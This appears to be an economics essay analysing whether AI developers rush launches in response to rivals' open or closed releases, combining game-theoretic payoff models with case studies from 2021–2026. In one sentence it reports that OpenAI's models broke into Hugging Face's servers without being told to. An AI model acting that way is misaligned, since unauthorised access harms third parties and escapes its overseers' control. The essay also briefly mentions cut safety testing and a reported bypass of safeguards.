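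Sometimes both firms wait for the other to go first. If the chance of being unsafe in the last table rises from 20% to 24%, a firm that launches alone earns only 0.02, while a firm that waits as its rival launches earns 0.30. Neither firm launches, and each earns 0.12, although each would earn 0.16 if they launched together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It hurts the firms, but not necessarily anyone else. They find that nobody should launch in the first period if the harm to society is large enough and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first.

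Drug companies learn from each other's failures. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed drug projects in mid-stage human trials between 1997 and 2014. Firms became more than twice as likely to drop their own project when a competitor abandoned a drug for the same disease that used the same technology. When the abandoned drug was for the same disease but used a different technology, there was no effect on average. Firms were therefore responding to evidence about their own drug, which outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor.

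This supports only half of the argument, because Krieger also says that drug companies have very little incentive to wait and see how competitors fare. Patents, long development times and expensive trials make them race. They use news of a rival's failure when it arrives, but they don't delay to get it. AI developers would probably find waiting easier, since they can launch a finished model within days. But they would get worse evidence, because a drug trial ends with a result, whereas damage from an AI model may appear late or be hard to trace to its source.

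Choi and colleagues assume that test results stay private. Whether firms should publish them may depend on how alike the firms are. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, study firms that receive separate signals about the same risky project and compete to invest first. If the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, the race uses up all the profit, and how much they disclose doesn't affect welfare. If some firms disclose more than others, policies that push all of them to disclose more can backfire.

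### From a certain launch to an actual release

In Choi and colleagues' game, both firms choose at the same moment in the first period, so neither can see the other launch and then hurry. The flip in the first table comes from a firm's belief that its rival will launch, as with the rumour about the bakery. A launch that everybody expected would therefore have no further effect on the day it happened.

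The game also has no third firm whose release could affect the other two. The closest substitute is to treat that outside firm as the rival and set its chance of launching at 100%. The first table then gives the right answer for a developer facing the outsider alone. If two developers faced the same outsider, each would also have to consider what the other would do, and all three would share the market. The game cannot show whether the outsider's release would push both developers to launch or whether one would keep testing.

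In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who could see each other's moves and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

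Players chose the unsafe option more often when their opponent had just done so, and also when they were falling behind. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The researchers planned the risk comparison in advance but looked for the effect of the opponent's moves only afterwards, so that effect needs replicating. The players were also volunteers, with no safety team or legal department to consult. Still, one would expect this pattern in the middle range, where the best choice is to match the other player.

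*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see and respond to each other's moves. Both keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both businesses. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. The outcome then depends on how confident each firm is that its rival is rational and would not keep racing regardless. If confidence is low, both race until disaster strikes. If it is high, two rational firms almost never race for ever. In between, either outcome is possible. A release that looks reckless could therefore do damage by making its developer seem like a firm that will never stop, even if the released model takes no customers from anyone.

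In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady pace. They compare two possible equilibria, racing and restraint, and find three ranges of risk similar to those of Choi and colleagues. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk both are, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

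In their model, when one firm gets ahead under restraint, the firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader eventually pauses. Catching up adds no danger because only the most advanced technology creates risk. Once the two are level, both pause if their technology is not too far beyond what safety research can handle, and both race if it is well beyond. A rival's advance can therefore set off either a short sprint to catch up or a lasting race, depending on how far it has pushed the technology past the safe level.

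## What changes when the weights are open

The game in Choi and colleagues has only two developers. A simple way to add a third is to let its release change the numbers the other two face. Suppose this third company publishes the weights of a model almost as good as theirs. Their profits may fall, and so may the blame they would get for an accident. They may have seen the release coming and acted beforehand. They may also learn from it how close their competitors are. These four effects don't all shift launch timing in the same direction.

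In the worked case, each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe model reduces its maker's payoff by 5, and a firm that launches first keeps 70% of the market. Under these assumptions, each firm does best by copying the other. The first row below repeats those payoffs, and every other row changes one thing.

| What the open release changes | Both wait | You launch, the rival waits | You wait, the rival launches | Both launch | Equilibrium |
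|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.384 | 0.296 | 0.34 | Both wait or both launch |
| All profits fall by a fifth | 0.352 | 0.107 | 0.237 | 0.172 | Both wait |
| First launcher's share falls to 60% | 0.44 | 0.312 | 0.368 | 0.34 | Both wait |
| Liability falls to 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.38 | Both launch |
| Only a firm that waits loses a fifth of its profits | 0.352 | 0.384 | 0.237 | 0.34 | Both launch |

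### Less to win

A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one makes customers less willing to pay. A firm that launches an untested model risks a liability payment in return for profits. When profits fall by a fifth and liability stays at 5, that risk is less worth taking, and each firm does better to wait whatever the other does. A fall of just over 8% would be enough to remove the rush equilibrium.

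The result holds only if the firms' liability stays the same. If the free model takes a fifth of the customers and the rest pay the old price, the firms may also cause a fifth less harm. Every number in the first row then shrinks by a fifth, and each firm's best choice is still to copy the other. If the free model instead forces the firms to cut their prices, they earn less from the same number of customers, so they have more reason to test. Price cuts should therefore slow launches more than a loss of customers does.

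The same loss of business to a free model can delay launches or speed them up, depending on whether launching early protects a firm from that loss. The second row assumes that the free model hurts all firms equally, including any that have already launched. But customers may settle on the free model because nothing better is on sale yet, and some won't come back. In the last row, only a firm that waits loses a fifth of its profits. Launching alone then earns 0.384, more than the 0.352 from waiting together, so both firms rush.

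An open release could also make launching first less valuable. Qi assumes that free alternatives make it easier for customers to switch. Once the first launcher's share falls to 60%, only the waiting equilibrium remains.

Gan (2026) finds a similar effect on the pace of research in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it beats human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the racing labs take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a head start counts for half as much, they take 29 months and the chance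 falls to 49%. A rule that sets one pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings at once. The labs slow to the pace of the common rule, although nobody has imposed one, because two reasons to hurry disappear. First, no lab can get ahead and win the prize. Second, no lab has a private frontier, which would give it the whole benefit of its own speed while it counted only a third of the risk it added. When all three labs share a frontier, one lab's extra research moves the arrival date and the risk in the same proportion, so the lab weighs them as the whole group would. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under full publication.

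Real releases differ greatly from this. Gan points out that a delayed release gives the publishing lab a head start, that keeping research private restores a reason to hurry, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A lab could regain the lead by quietly withholding a finding, so full publication is not self-enforcing. Open weights also differ from open findings, because developers usually keep their training data and code private.

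Gan's numbers still give a reason to think partial openness might matter. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, but a three-month head start multiplies them by only about 1.25. If open models kept every competitor within three months of the leader, labs would gain less from racing ahead, though still something.

### Less to blame

Developers hold back dangerous models partly because they expect people to blame or sue them when something goes wrong. Once an equally dangerous model is free to download, a developer can argue that its own launch makes little difference. This is the marginal-risk argument, which judges a launch by the harm it adds to what people could already do. Anthropic used a version of it to defend Fable 5, and Moonshot made a similar argument when it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with an open DeepSeek model.

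A small drop in liability is enough to make firms stop waiting. In the worked case, each firm launches regardless of what the other does once liability falls below 4.72, less than 6% under its starting value.

The argument is sometimes right, because keeping a tool off the market protects no one if attackers already have an equivalent, and it may deprive defenders. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how long chosen users should have a model before everyone else does, and how much liability its maker should bear. A longer head start calls for liability at least as high as a shorter one does, because the maker's incentives have more effect while attackers lack access. A rival that publishes comparable weights gives attackers access whatever the first developer does. The case for restricted access then weakens, and on Gans's reasoning the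 case for high liability may also weaken.

But the argument holds only if a comparable open model exists, and open models still trail the strongest closed ones by months, especially at hacking. A company that launches the most capable model gives attackers something they cannot download. The argument is therefore much stronger for a company in Mistral's position than for one in Anthropic's.

Small additions also accumulate. Suppose ten developers launch models in turn, each raising expected damage 5% above its previous level. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but expected damage ends up 63% higher than at the start. A developer that compares its model only with the latest release leaves out the increases from earlier ones.

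Safeguards on a hosted model also remain useful after another developer publishes weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is so large that an attacker needs either a lot of expensive hardware or a company willing to host it. Many people with bad intentions won't go that far and will use whatever is easiest. If a developer drops its safeguards because experts could get the same help elsewhere, it also helps people who would never have gone to that trouble.

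Even where the argument is correct about the harm to the public, the developer's own losses may not shrink. A hospital that loses its records will pursue the company whose model the attacker used, and newspapers will name that company. A court might ask whether the attack would have happened anyway, but it is hard to predict how much weight it would give the answer. In the game, only the losses a developer expects for itself affect when it launches. An open release can therefore reduce the harm that a rival's launch would add without making the rival launch sooner. It can also make a rival launch sooner without reducing that harm, if the rival comes to believe that nobody will blame it.

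An open release may cut both profits and liability, so the result depends on the ratio of liability to one period's profit. If the first launcher gets a 70% share, both firms rush when the ratio is below 4.72 and both wait when it is above 5.44. In between, each firm does what the other does. An open release that cuts profits by a fifth and liability by 8% raises the ratio from 5 to 5.75, so the firms wait. If it cuts liability by 30% instead, the ratio falls to about 4.4 and they rush. A smaller first-mover advantage lowers both limits. At a 60% share, the firms copy each other when the ratio is between 4.36 and 4.72, so the fall in liability to 4.6 that made both firms rush in the table no longer does so.

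### Seeing the release coming

The leading firm may change its plans before anyone publishes weights. Qi studies a faster and a slower firm, each of which can launch a closed model or publish its weights. Publishing brings in no direct revenue, but it reduces the first-mover advantage for all later launches. That can suit the slower firm, which would get only 30% of a closed market. If it has other businesses that gain from cheap AI, it may prefer to publish and make the market less valuable to its rival. Qi uses this to explain why Meta published its Llama models while trailing OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

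Qi also concludes that the slower firm's plan makes the leader launch sooner, because the leader wants to make its money before the free model arrives. The proof is a one-sentence argument that the threat lowers the leader's payoff from delay and therefore brings the first launch forward. Qi gives no calculation to support this, and some of Qi's other results suggest the opposite.

One argument is that a smaller first-mover advantage delays the first launch, so a free model that shrinks the advantage for every developer should slow the race.

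The slower firm's motives also affect when the leader launches. In the closed race, the leader launches at 0.38 only because its rival would otherwise launch first and take 70% of the market. A rival that plans to give its model away would not profit from that share. Suppose the leader knows that the free model will come out at date 2, and that it will get 70% of the market if it launches before then but 60% if it launches afterwards. The leader earns 0.50 by launching just before date 2 and 0.43 by waiting until 2.40, the date it would choose without a competitor. It therefore launches just before date 2, a little earlier than it would without a competitor but much later than in the closed race.

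Qi is right in one version of the model, where each firm earns a steady income after launching and a free model at date 4 halves both firms' incomes from then on. This makes time on the market before date 4 worth more than time after it. A firm with no competitor would launch at 1.94 instead of 2.40, and the first launch in the race would move from 0.38 to 0.33. But if the free model also cut the first launcher's share to 60% from the start, the first launch would come later, at 0.62, because the calming effect would be stronger.

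In Choi and colleagues' game, an expected open release does not make developers launch sooner. If the free model arrives in the second period and takes a fifth of that period's profits, the gain from being first falls from 0.144 to 0.115, while the loss from launching an untested model stays the same. The firms can still end up either waiting or rushing, but if the free model took more than 31%, they would only wait. This result differs from Qi's because an untested launch loses money on average in this game, so a firm has no early income to collect, whereas Qi's firms always profit from launching. Whether a coming free model hurries a developer therefore depends on whether the developer's unfinished product would make money now.

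Qi cites the faster pace of launches after Llama as evidence. Many other things changed in those years, including how much money investors put into AI, so the faster pace alone isn't enough to conclude that Llama's release made rivals launch sooner.

### Learning that a rival is close

A release shows competitors that a certain ability is achievable and who has achieved it. Closed launches do this too, since anyone can pay to test the product. Open weights add certainty and detail, because competitors can run any test they like, see the model's size and work out what it costs to run.

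The effect depends on what competitors believed before the release. In Qi's example, a leader that thinks its rival is half as fast can safely wait until about 0.62. If a release shows that the rival is just as fast, the safe date moves earlier, to 0.38. A disappointing release lets a leader that had been hurrying for fear of its rival wait longer.

Several economists have found that firms can wait more easily when they don't know how far along their rivals are. In Hendricks's model, each firm is either an innovator, which can launch first, or an imitator, which can only copy after someone else has launched. No firm knows which type its rival is. An innovator can therefore hold back and pass for an imitator, which gives its rival less reason to fear being second. Suppose the payoffs to leading and following grow linearly at rates *a* and *b*, and *q* is the chance that the rival is an imitator.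 Innovators are then certain to wait for a fraction *q*^((*a* − *b*)/*a*) of the period during which leading is better than following. If (*a* − *b*)/*a* is 0.2, they wait for 55% of that period when the chance that the rival is an imitator is 5%, and for 40% of it when the chance is only 1%.

Developers go back to racing to launch early when they have no doubt that a rival could launch first. A strong release from a company that everyone had taken for an imitator could therefore do a lot of damage, because it removes that doubt. Open weights might also have the opposite effect by giving weaker companies something to copy. Those companies become better imitators, but they don't threaten the leader's position because imitators never launch first.

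Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model two competitors whose innovations improve by random jumps that only their owners can see. Each pays a running cost to stay in the race and can end it at any time by releasing its innovation, for instance by filing a patent. In the equilibrium they study, a competitor releases once its innovation is good enough, and that standard falls over time. The longer its rival waits, the more each competitor fears that the rival is about to release, so it may publish in June a result it would have held back in January.

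Hopenhayn and Squintani find that, under some conditions on the payoffs, the race lasts longer on average when progress is secret than when it is public. When progress is public, each competitor can see when the other is nearly ready to move and wants to move slightly sooner, which pushes both to move earlier and earlier. Secrecy hides when a rival is nearly ready. Even so, the race ends earlier than it would if the two worked as a team and each one's payoff depended only on its own innovation.

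An open release temporarily makes the game more like the public version. It shows exactly how good one company's model was on the day it came out, but the company then develops its next model in private. The effect should be strongest just after a release and fade as the information ages.

Firms that are already racing hurry less when they can't see each other. But firms that have agreed to hold back, even tacitly, need to see each other to trust the arrangement, which is why secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Open weights could therefore make racing firms hurry more, but help firms that have agreed to wait keep their agreement.

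The news may also be about danger. In the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, several firms consider the same risky project, and each may privately discover that it will fail. If nobody else has invested, a rival may have found a problem and quietly dropped out. Being first to invest is therefore slightly bad news about the project. This effect, which economists call a winner's curse, makes firms wait until they are surer that the project is sound.

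Suppose two firms are considering a project that starts with a 50% chance of being good, and investing pays only if that chance reaches 80%. If the project is bad, each firm has about a 10% chance per month of discovering this. When all failures become public, the firms invest after 6.9 months without bad news. When all failures stay secret, nobody invests before 13.9 months. Sharing failures halves the wait without making the firms more reckless, because they are 80% confident in both cases. Rivals could likewise launch sooner after an open release because everyone has learned faster from a model that anyone can test. But a company publishes the model that worked and seldom the attempts it abandoned, so its rivals see successes much more often than failures.

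### Warnings that rivals read as progress reports

A developer can also reveal its progress by warning people. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access while defenders fixed them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded the restricted-access programme for security work that it had run since February. Ding says that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The effect is clearer in another case, in which OpenAI, by its own account, began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else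 had made a breakthrough.

In Ding's model, a lab finds solid proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. If it does, defenders use the warning to protect themselves. A rival learns that speeding up is riskier than it thought, but also that the lab is probably advanced, since advanced labs find such dangers more often. That makes catching up more valuable, but a lead too large to close would discourage the rival.

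Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the labs that find such proof are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up only if there is at least a 50% chance that it faces an advanced lab. Publishing a warning harms a lab by anything from 0 to 10 and benefits it by 2. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2, so advanced labs keep quiet more often. As a result, only half of the labs that warn are advanced, and the rival speeds up after one warning in four. If a government then doubles the benefit of publishing to 4, labs issue twice as many warnings and the rival speeds up after half of them, so it speeds up four times as often overall. Anyone who looked only at the published warnings would see nothing wrong, because half still come from advanced labs.

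Voluntary warnings can still lower the risk overall, even though some of them speed the rival up. Ding proves that they do when a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. That guarantee can fail if outside rewards also give the lab a reason to warn. Adding a confidential channel to a narrower audience can also sharply reduce the chance that each public warning speeds the rival up.

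Ding assumes that the rival believes the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* drops that assumption. Two labs each have a private system for detecting dangers, and they decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share their evidence. A lab that hears a warning may suspect its competitor of exaggerating to slow it down, and sharing only the most alarming findings makes the suspicion worse. Both labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place, and they fail to act together even when the evidence is compelling.

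In this model, a warning is most credible when the rival could almost verify it alone. Open weights make this possible for warnings about the released AI, since any lab can download it and repeat the test. They don't help with warnings about the strongest closed AI, because competitors have nothing comparable to test. Those competitors have to trust the company that built it or wait until they have built something as dangerous themselves.

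## What happened after real AI releases

A company that launches a model a week after its competitor may be reacting to it, or it may have chosen the date a month earlier. Telling which requires knowing what the company had planned before the competitor's launch. Even if the company did move its launch forward, it may not have skipped safety tests, because it could also have saved time by dropping a feature or assigning more staff.

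### ChatGPT, Gemini 3 and two alarmed rivals

The clearest cases of developers rushing to launch followed releases of closed models. Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021. No competitor offered anything like it for the next 18 months, and Google kept it out of general use, partly for fear that wrong answers would damage its reputation. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

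Google may also have cut its safety review short. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the head of the company's responsible-innovation team had overruled reviewers' risk evaluation, which concluded that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. Google said the analysis had gone to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Few real cases come closer to the middle range in Choi and colleagues' game, where a firm launches if its rival does and otherwise waits. Google also had an unusual amount to lose, because people might have switched from its search engine to ChatGPT for some questions.

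Three years later the positions were reversed. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and early in December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", telling staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported that OpenAI had planned to release it later in the month. An OpenAI executive told journalists that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason the model was coming out that week, and that the company had been working on it for many months.

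The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI could not have trained a new model in three weeks, so Gemini 3 can only have affected the launch date of a model that was nearly finished. It probably moved the launch forward by a week or two. According to The Wall Street Journal, some employees had asked for more time to improve the model, which suggests that the rush lowered its quality somewhat. The request doesn't show that OpenAI dropped any safety tests.

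### DeepSeek R1 and a date already announced

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, and shares in several large technology companies fell sharply a week later. That evening, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman posted that R1 was impressive and promised that "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. OpenAI launched a new model, o3-mini, four days later. This looks like a very clear case of an open release making a rival launch sooner.

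But OpenAI had chosen the date before R1 came out. It had previewed o3-mini in December and planned to launch it by the end of January, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI finalises 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman wrote that the final version was ready and would ship in about two weeks. In the same post, reprinted by Windows Central, he thanked the outside researchers who had tested the model for safety. OpenAI (2025) launched it on 31 January, exactly two weeks later. R1 therefore didn't change the launch date or the outside testing, which was already over.

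Altman may have had other releases in mind. OpenAI had planned to launch the full o3 model after o3-mini. In February he said the company would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of selling it separately, and in April he reversed that decision. The model came out on 16 April, almost four months after its preview. Because OpenAI changed its plans twice, there is no fixed date from which to measure whether it launched o3 sooner.

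Altman's view of R1 also changed with his audience. Three days after the post, he said at an event in Washington that R1 was "wildly overstated" and at a capability level OpenAI had reached "quite some time ago", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek*. A chief executive whose investors have just been frightened has good reason to promise to move faster, whether or not any schedule changes, so the promise is weak evidence of what OpenAI did.

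R1 seems to have had more effect on what OpenAI offered, and to whom. Within days, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. On the day o3-mini launched, he told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, and two months later he announced that the company would publish one. Neither step required shorter testing, and the plan to publish an open model led to one of the longest public delays of that year.

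### Testing time falls from months to days

The best evidence that a leading developer has cut its safety testing comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. According to a summary of the report, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who said tests had become less thorough, with fewer people and less time to reduce the risks (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (*OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, City AM).

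OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had sped up its evaluations. That could explain why testing took less time, but not why the people doing the testing found it less thorough.

The cause is harder to establish. The report came less than three months after R1, but it compares 2023 with 2025. Over those two years, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI all launched competing models, most of them closed, and OpenAI began launching far more often. A company that launches every 45 days and tests each model for six months has four models in testing at once. If it has staff to test only one at a time, each model gets 45 days, even if nobody there is worried about a particular rival.

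If OpenAI cut its tests because it expected others to launch, the haste would not show up in the dates after any single release.

### The delay that outlasted Kimi K2

OpenAI's promised open-weight model gave it a reason to test for longer. It first postponed the model in June 2025, when Altman hinted at something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. It then planned to launch in the week of 14 July, but on 11 July Altman announced another delay, without a new date, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, the company's head of research for the project, on the high standard: "This one can't be deprecated", meaning withdrawn.

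Moonshot published Kimi K2, a strong and much larger open model, on the same day. OpenAI still waited until 5 August, about three weeks after its planned date, to launch two models under the name gpt-oss. This is evidence against the idea that a rival's open release ends safety delays. Fortune's (2025) coverage focused mainly on how little the models revealed about the company's private ones.

Some people online suspected that K2 had caused the delay because OpenAI feared its own model would compare poorly. Gizmodo found no confirmation, and quoted an AI entrepreneur, Yuchen Jin, who had heard that OpenAI discovered a serious problem just before the release. Whether OpenAI was worried about safety or embarrassment, K2 did not make it launch sooner.

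The delay cost OpenAI little revenue, though, because the company earns its money from closed models. Subscribers had little reason to cancel ChatGPT because a free model came three weeks late. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how long OpenAI would hold back a product it sells.

### Mythos, Fable and a summer of government orders

Anthropic could have sold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to organisations defending software. OpenAI then expanded its own restricted programme, though it was not simply copying, because its programme was older than Anthropic's. It's unclear whether OpenAI gave anything up, since it may never have intended a general launch for the models in its programme.

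Anthropic ended the restriction within about two months. On 28 May it said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would offer models of this strength to every customer within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It released Fable 5 on 9 June. The model passed most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, and Anthropic accepted that this would sometimes block legitimate work.

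It is unclear whether competition shortened the wait. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said that the company was releasing the model because it had more confidence in its safeguards, and that it had wanted to make the model generally available "as soon as we could". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, so it had a reason to want a strong product on sale even without competitors. The thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards before launch suggest that Anthropic didn't skip its tests, but they can't show how long it would have tested with no competitors.

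On 12 June, the US government issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, after Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready for a general launch and had not planned to restrict it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release it to a small group first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI complied but said the process should not become the long-term default. Government specialists tested the model further, and OpenAI launched it to everyone on 9 July. A White House official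 said no permission was required and timing rested "entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Whoever made the final decision, these dates do not show what the two companies would have done by themselves. Without the government interventions, Fable 5 would have been on sale continuously from 9 June, and GPT-5.6 would probably have followed about two and a half weeks later. Instead, Fable 5 returned and GPT-5.6 launched within eight days of each other in July. The dates were that close because the two interventions ended at about the same time, although the timing looks like a race. The withdrawal of Fable 5 does not work as a natural experiment either. It took a leading rival off the market for 19 days, which might have given OpenAI room to wait, but the request to limit GPT-5.6 came during those same days. It is therefore impossible to tell whether any extra waiting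 by OpenAI was a response to reduced competition or compliance with the request.

### Kimi K3 and the next launches

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, Beijing time, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Few open releases have been more likely to change rivals' plans. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which had been among the best closed models that spring, but trailed Fable 5. Western analysts had mostly assumed that Chinese models were at least six months behind (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). After K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put the gap at "a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026).

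K3's two-stage release also helps separate the effect of a new competitor from the effect of open weights. Moonshot first sold K3 only through its own service, and within three days it had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. It could take few customers from its rivals until other companies could host the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected large hosting platforms to offer K3 as soon as they had the weights (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

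Anthropic launched next, releasing Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, a week after K3 launched and three days before anyone could download K3. Anthropic can't have developed a model in a week, but it could have brought the launch forward. Counting Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June and Sonnet 5 later in June, it had been launching a model about every 19 days. At that pace, it had about a one-in-three chance of launching within any given eight days, so the timing is unremarkable. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the model's main selling point, a setting for how much effort it spends, to customers' complaints about large bills. Anthropic gave Opus 5 stronger safeguards against hacking than Opus 4.8 had, so there is no sign that it saved time on safeguards.

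Google did not launch its largest model sooner. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but missed that date because the model was weak at coding, according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026). Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the model was still unreleased in early September. The delay was over quality rather than safety, and it continued even though one of the world's best models had become free to download, since a company will only launch sooner if it thinks the product is worth launching.

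Google's releases of small models did speed up. The first of the four Flash models appeared in May, the second about nine weeks later, around 22 July, and the next two at three-week intervals. The third, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an introductory price of half its predecessor's original price, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). Small, cheap models compete most directly with open ones, so pressure from open weights would be expected to lead to faster releases and lower prices. However, the second model must have been almost ready before K3 appeared. OpenAI had also put two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 on sale on 9 July, which could have had the same effect.

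OpenAI took longer, releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 48 days after K3 and at first only to partners. *GPT 6*, a commentator's record of the model's development, lists a pause from 14 to 28 August in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Whatever the reason, a company racing to answer Moonshot would not choose to stop training for two weeks. OpenAI also had other worries, since its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July without being told to.

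The clearest claims of acceleration concern Moonshot's Chinese rivals. The Straits Times reported that Chinese developers were already shortening their release cycles before Moonshot's K3, after Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 scored close to the best American models. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 on 18 August, about a month after K3. The pace then slowed. In mid-October Lambert was asking where Moonshot and Zhipu had gone, and Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came 99 days after K3. If each open release among Chinese developers was prompting the next, that stopped after GLM-5.3.

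### The open releases of October 2026

Capelouto (2026) reported in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* that several Western companies released open models in one week at the start of October. The following week, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, ahead of Reflection and Mistral.

Meta had planned this release. When it released a much smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company was preparing to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Lambert thinks that Muse Spark Open is that model with extra safety training, which Meta added because people would run it without the safeguards of Meta's own service. Lambert estimates that this training lowered its score on an index of overall ability by one point. By the time Muse Spark Open came out, Meta had launched the newer Muse Spark 1.3 as a closed product. Meta therefore accepted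 a slightly weaker model and a delay to prepare an open release, in a month when several competitors were about to publish.

This doesn't rule out a race over the last few days. Meta may have chosen its date because it saw that Reflection and Mistral were close, which would be preemption. But the safety work was done by then, so moving the release by a few days would not have reduced testing. Mistral left its weights unpublished for at least some days after losing the chance to be first. The episode fits the basic launch game, in which the second firm has no reason to hurry once another has launched.

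### Four launches in a week

Qi took launches by four companies within seven days in November 2025 as evidence that developers race. xAI launched Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, OpenAI launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.5 With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities*, 2025).

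Suppose that *n* companies launch independently and at random, each at an average rate of *r* launches a day. For all of them to launch within *w* days, one must go first, and there are *n* companies that could, so this happens at a rate of *nr* a day. Each of the others must then launch in the next *w* days, and the chance of that is about *rw*. Multiplying these together gives an expected number of clusters a day of

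*n* · *r*ⁿ · *w*ⁿ⁻¹

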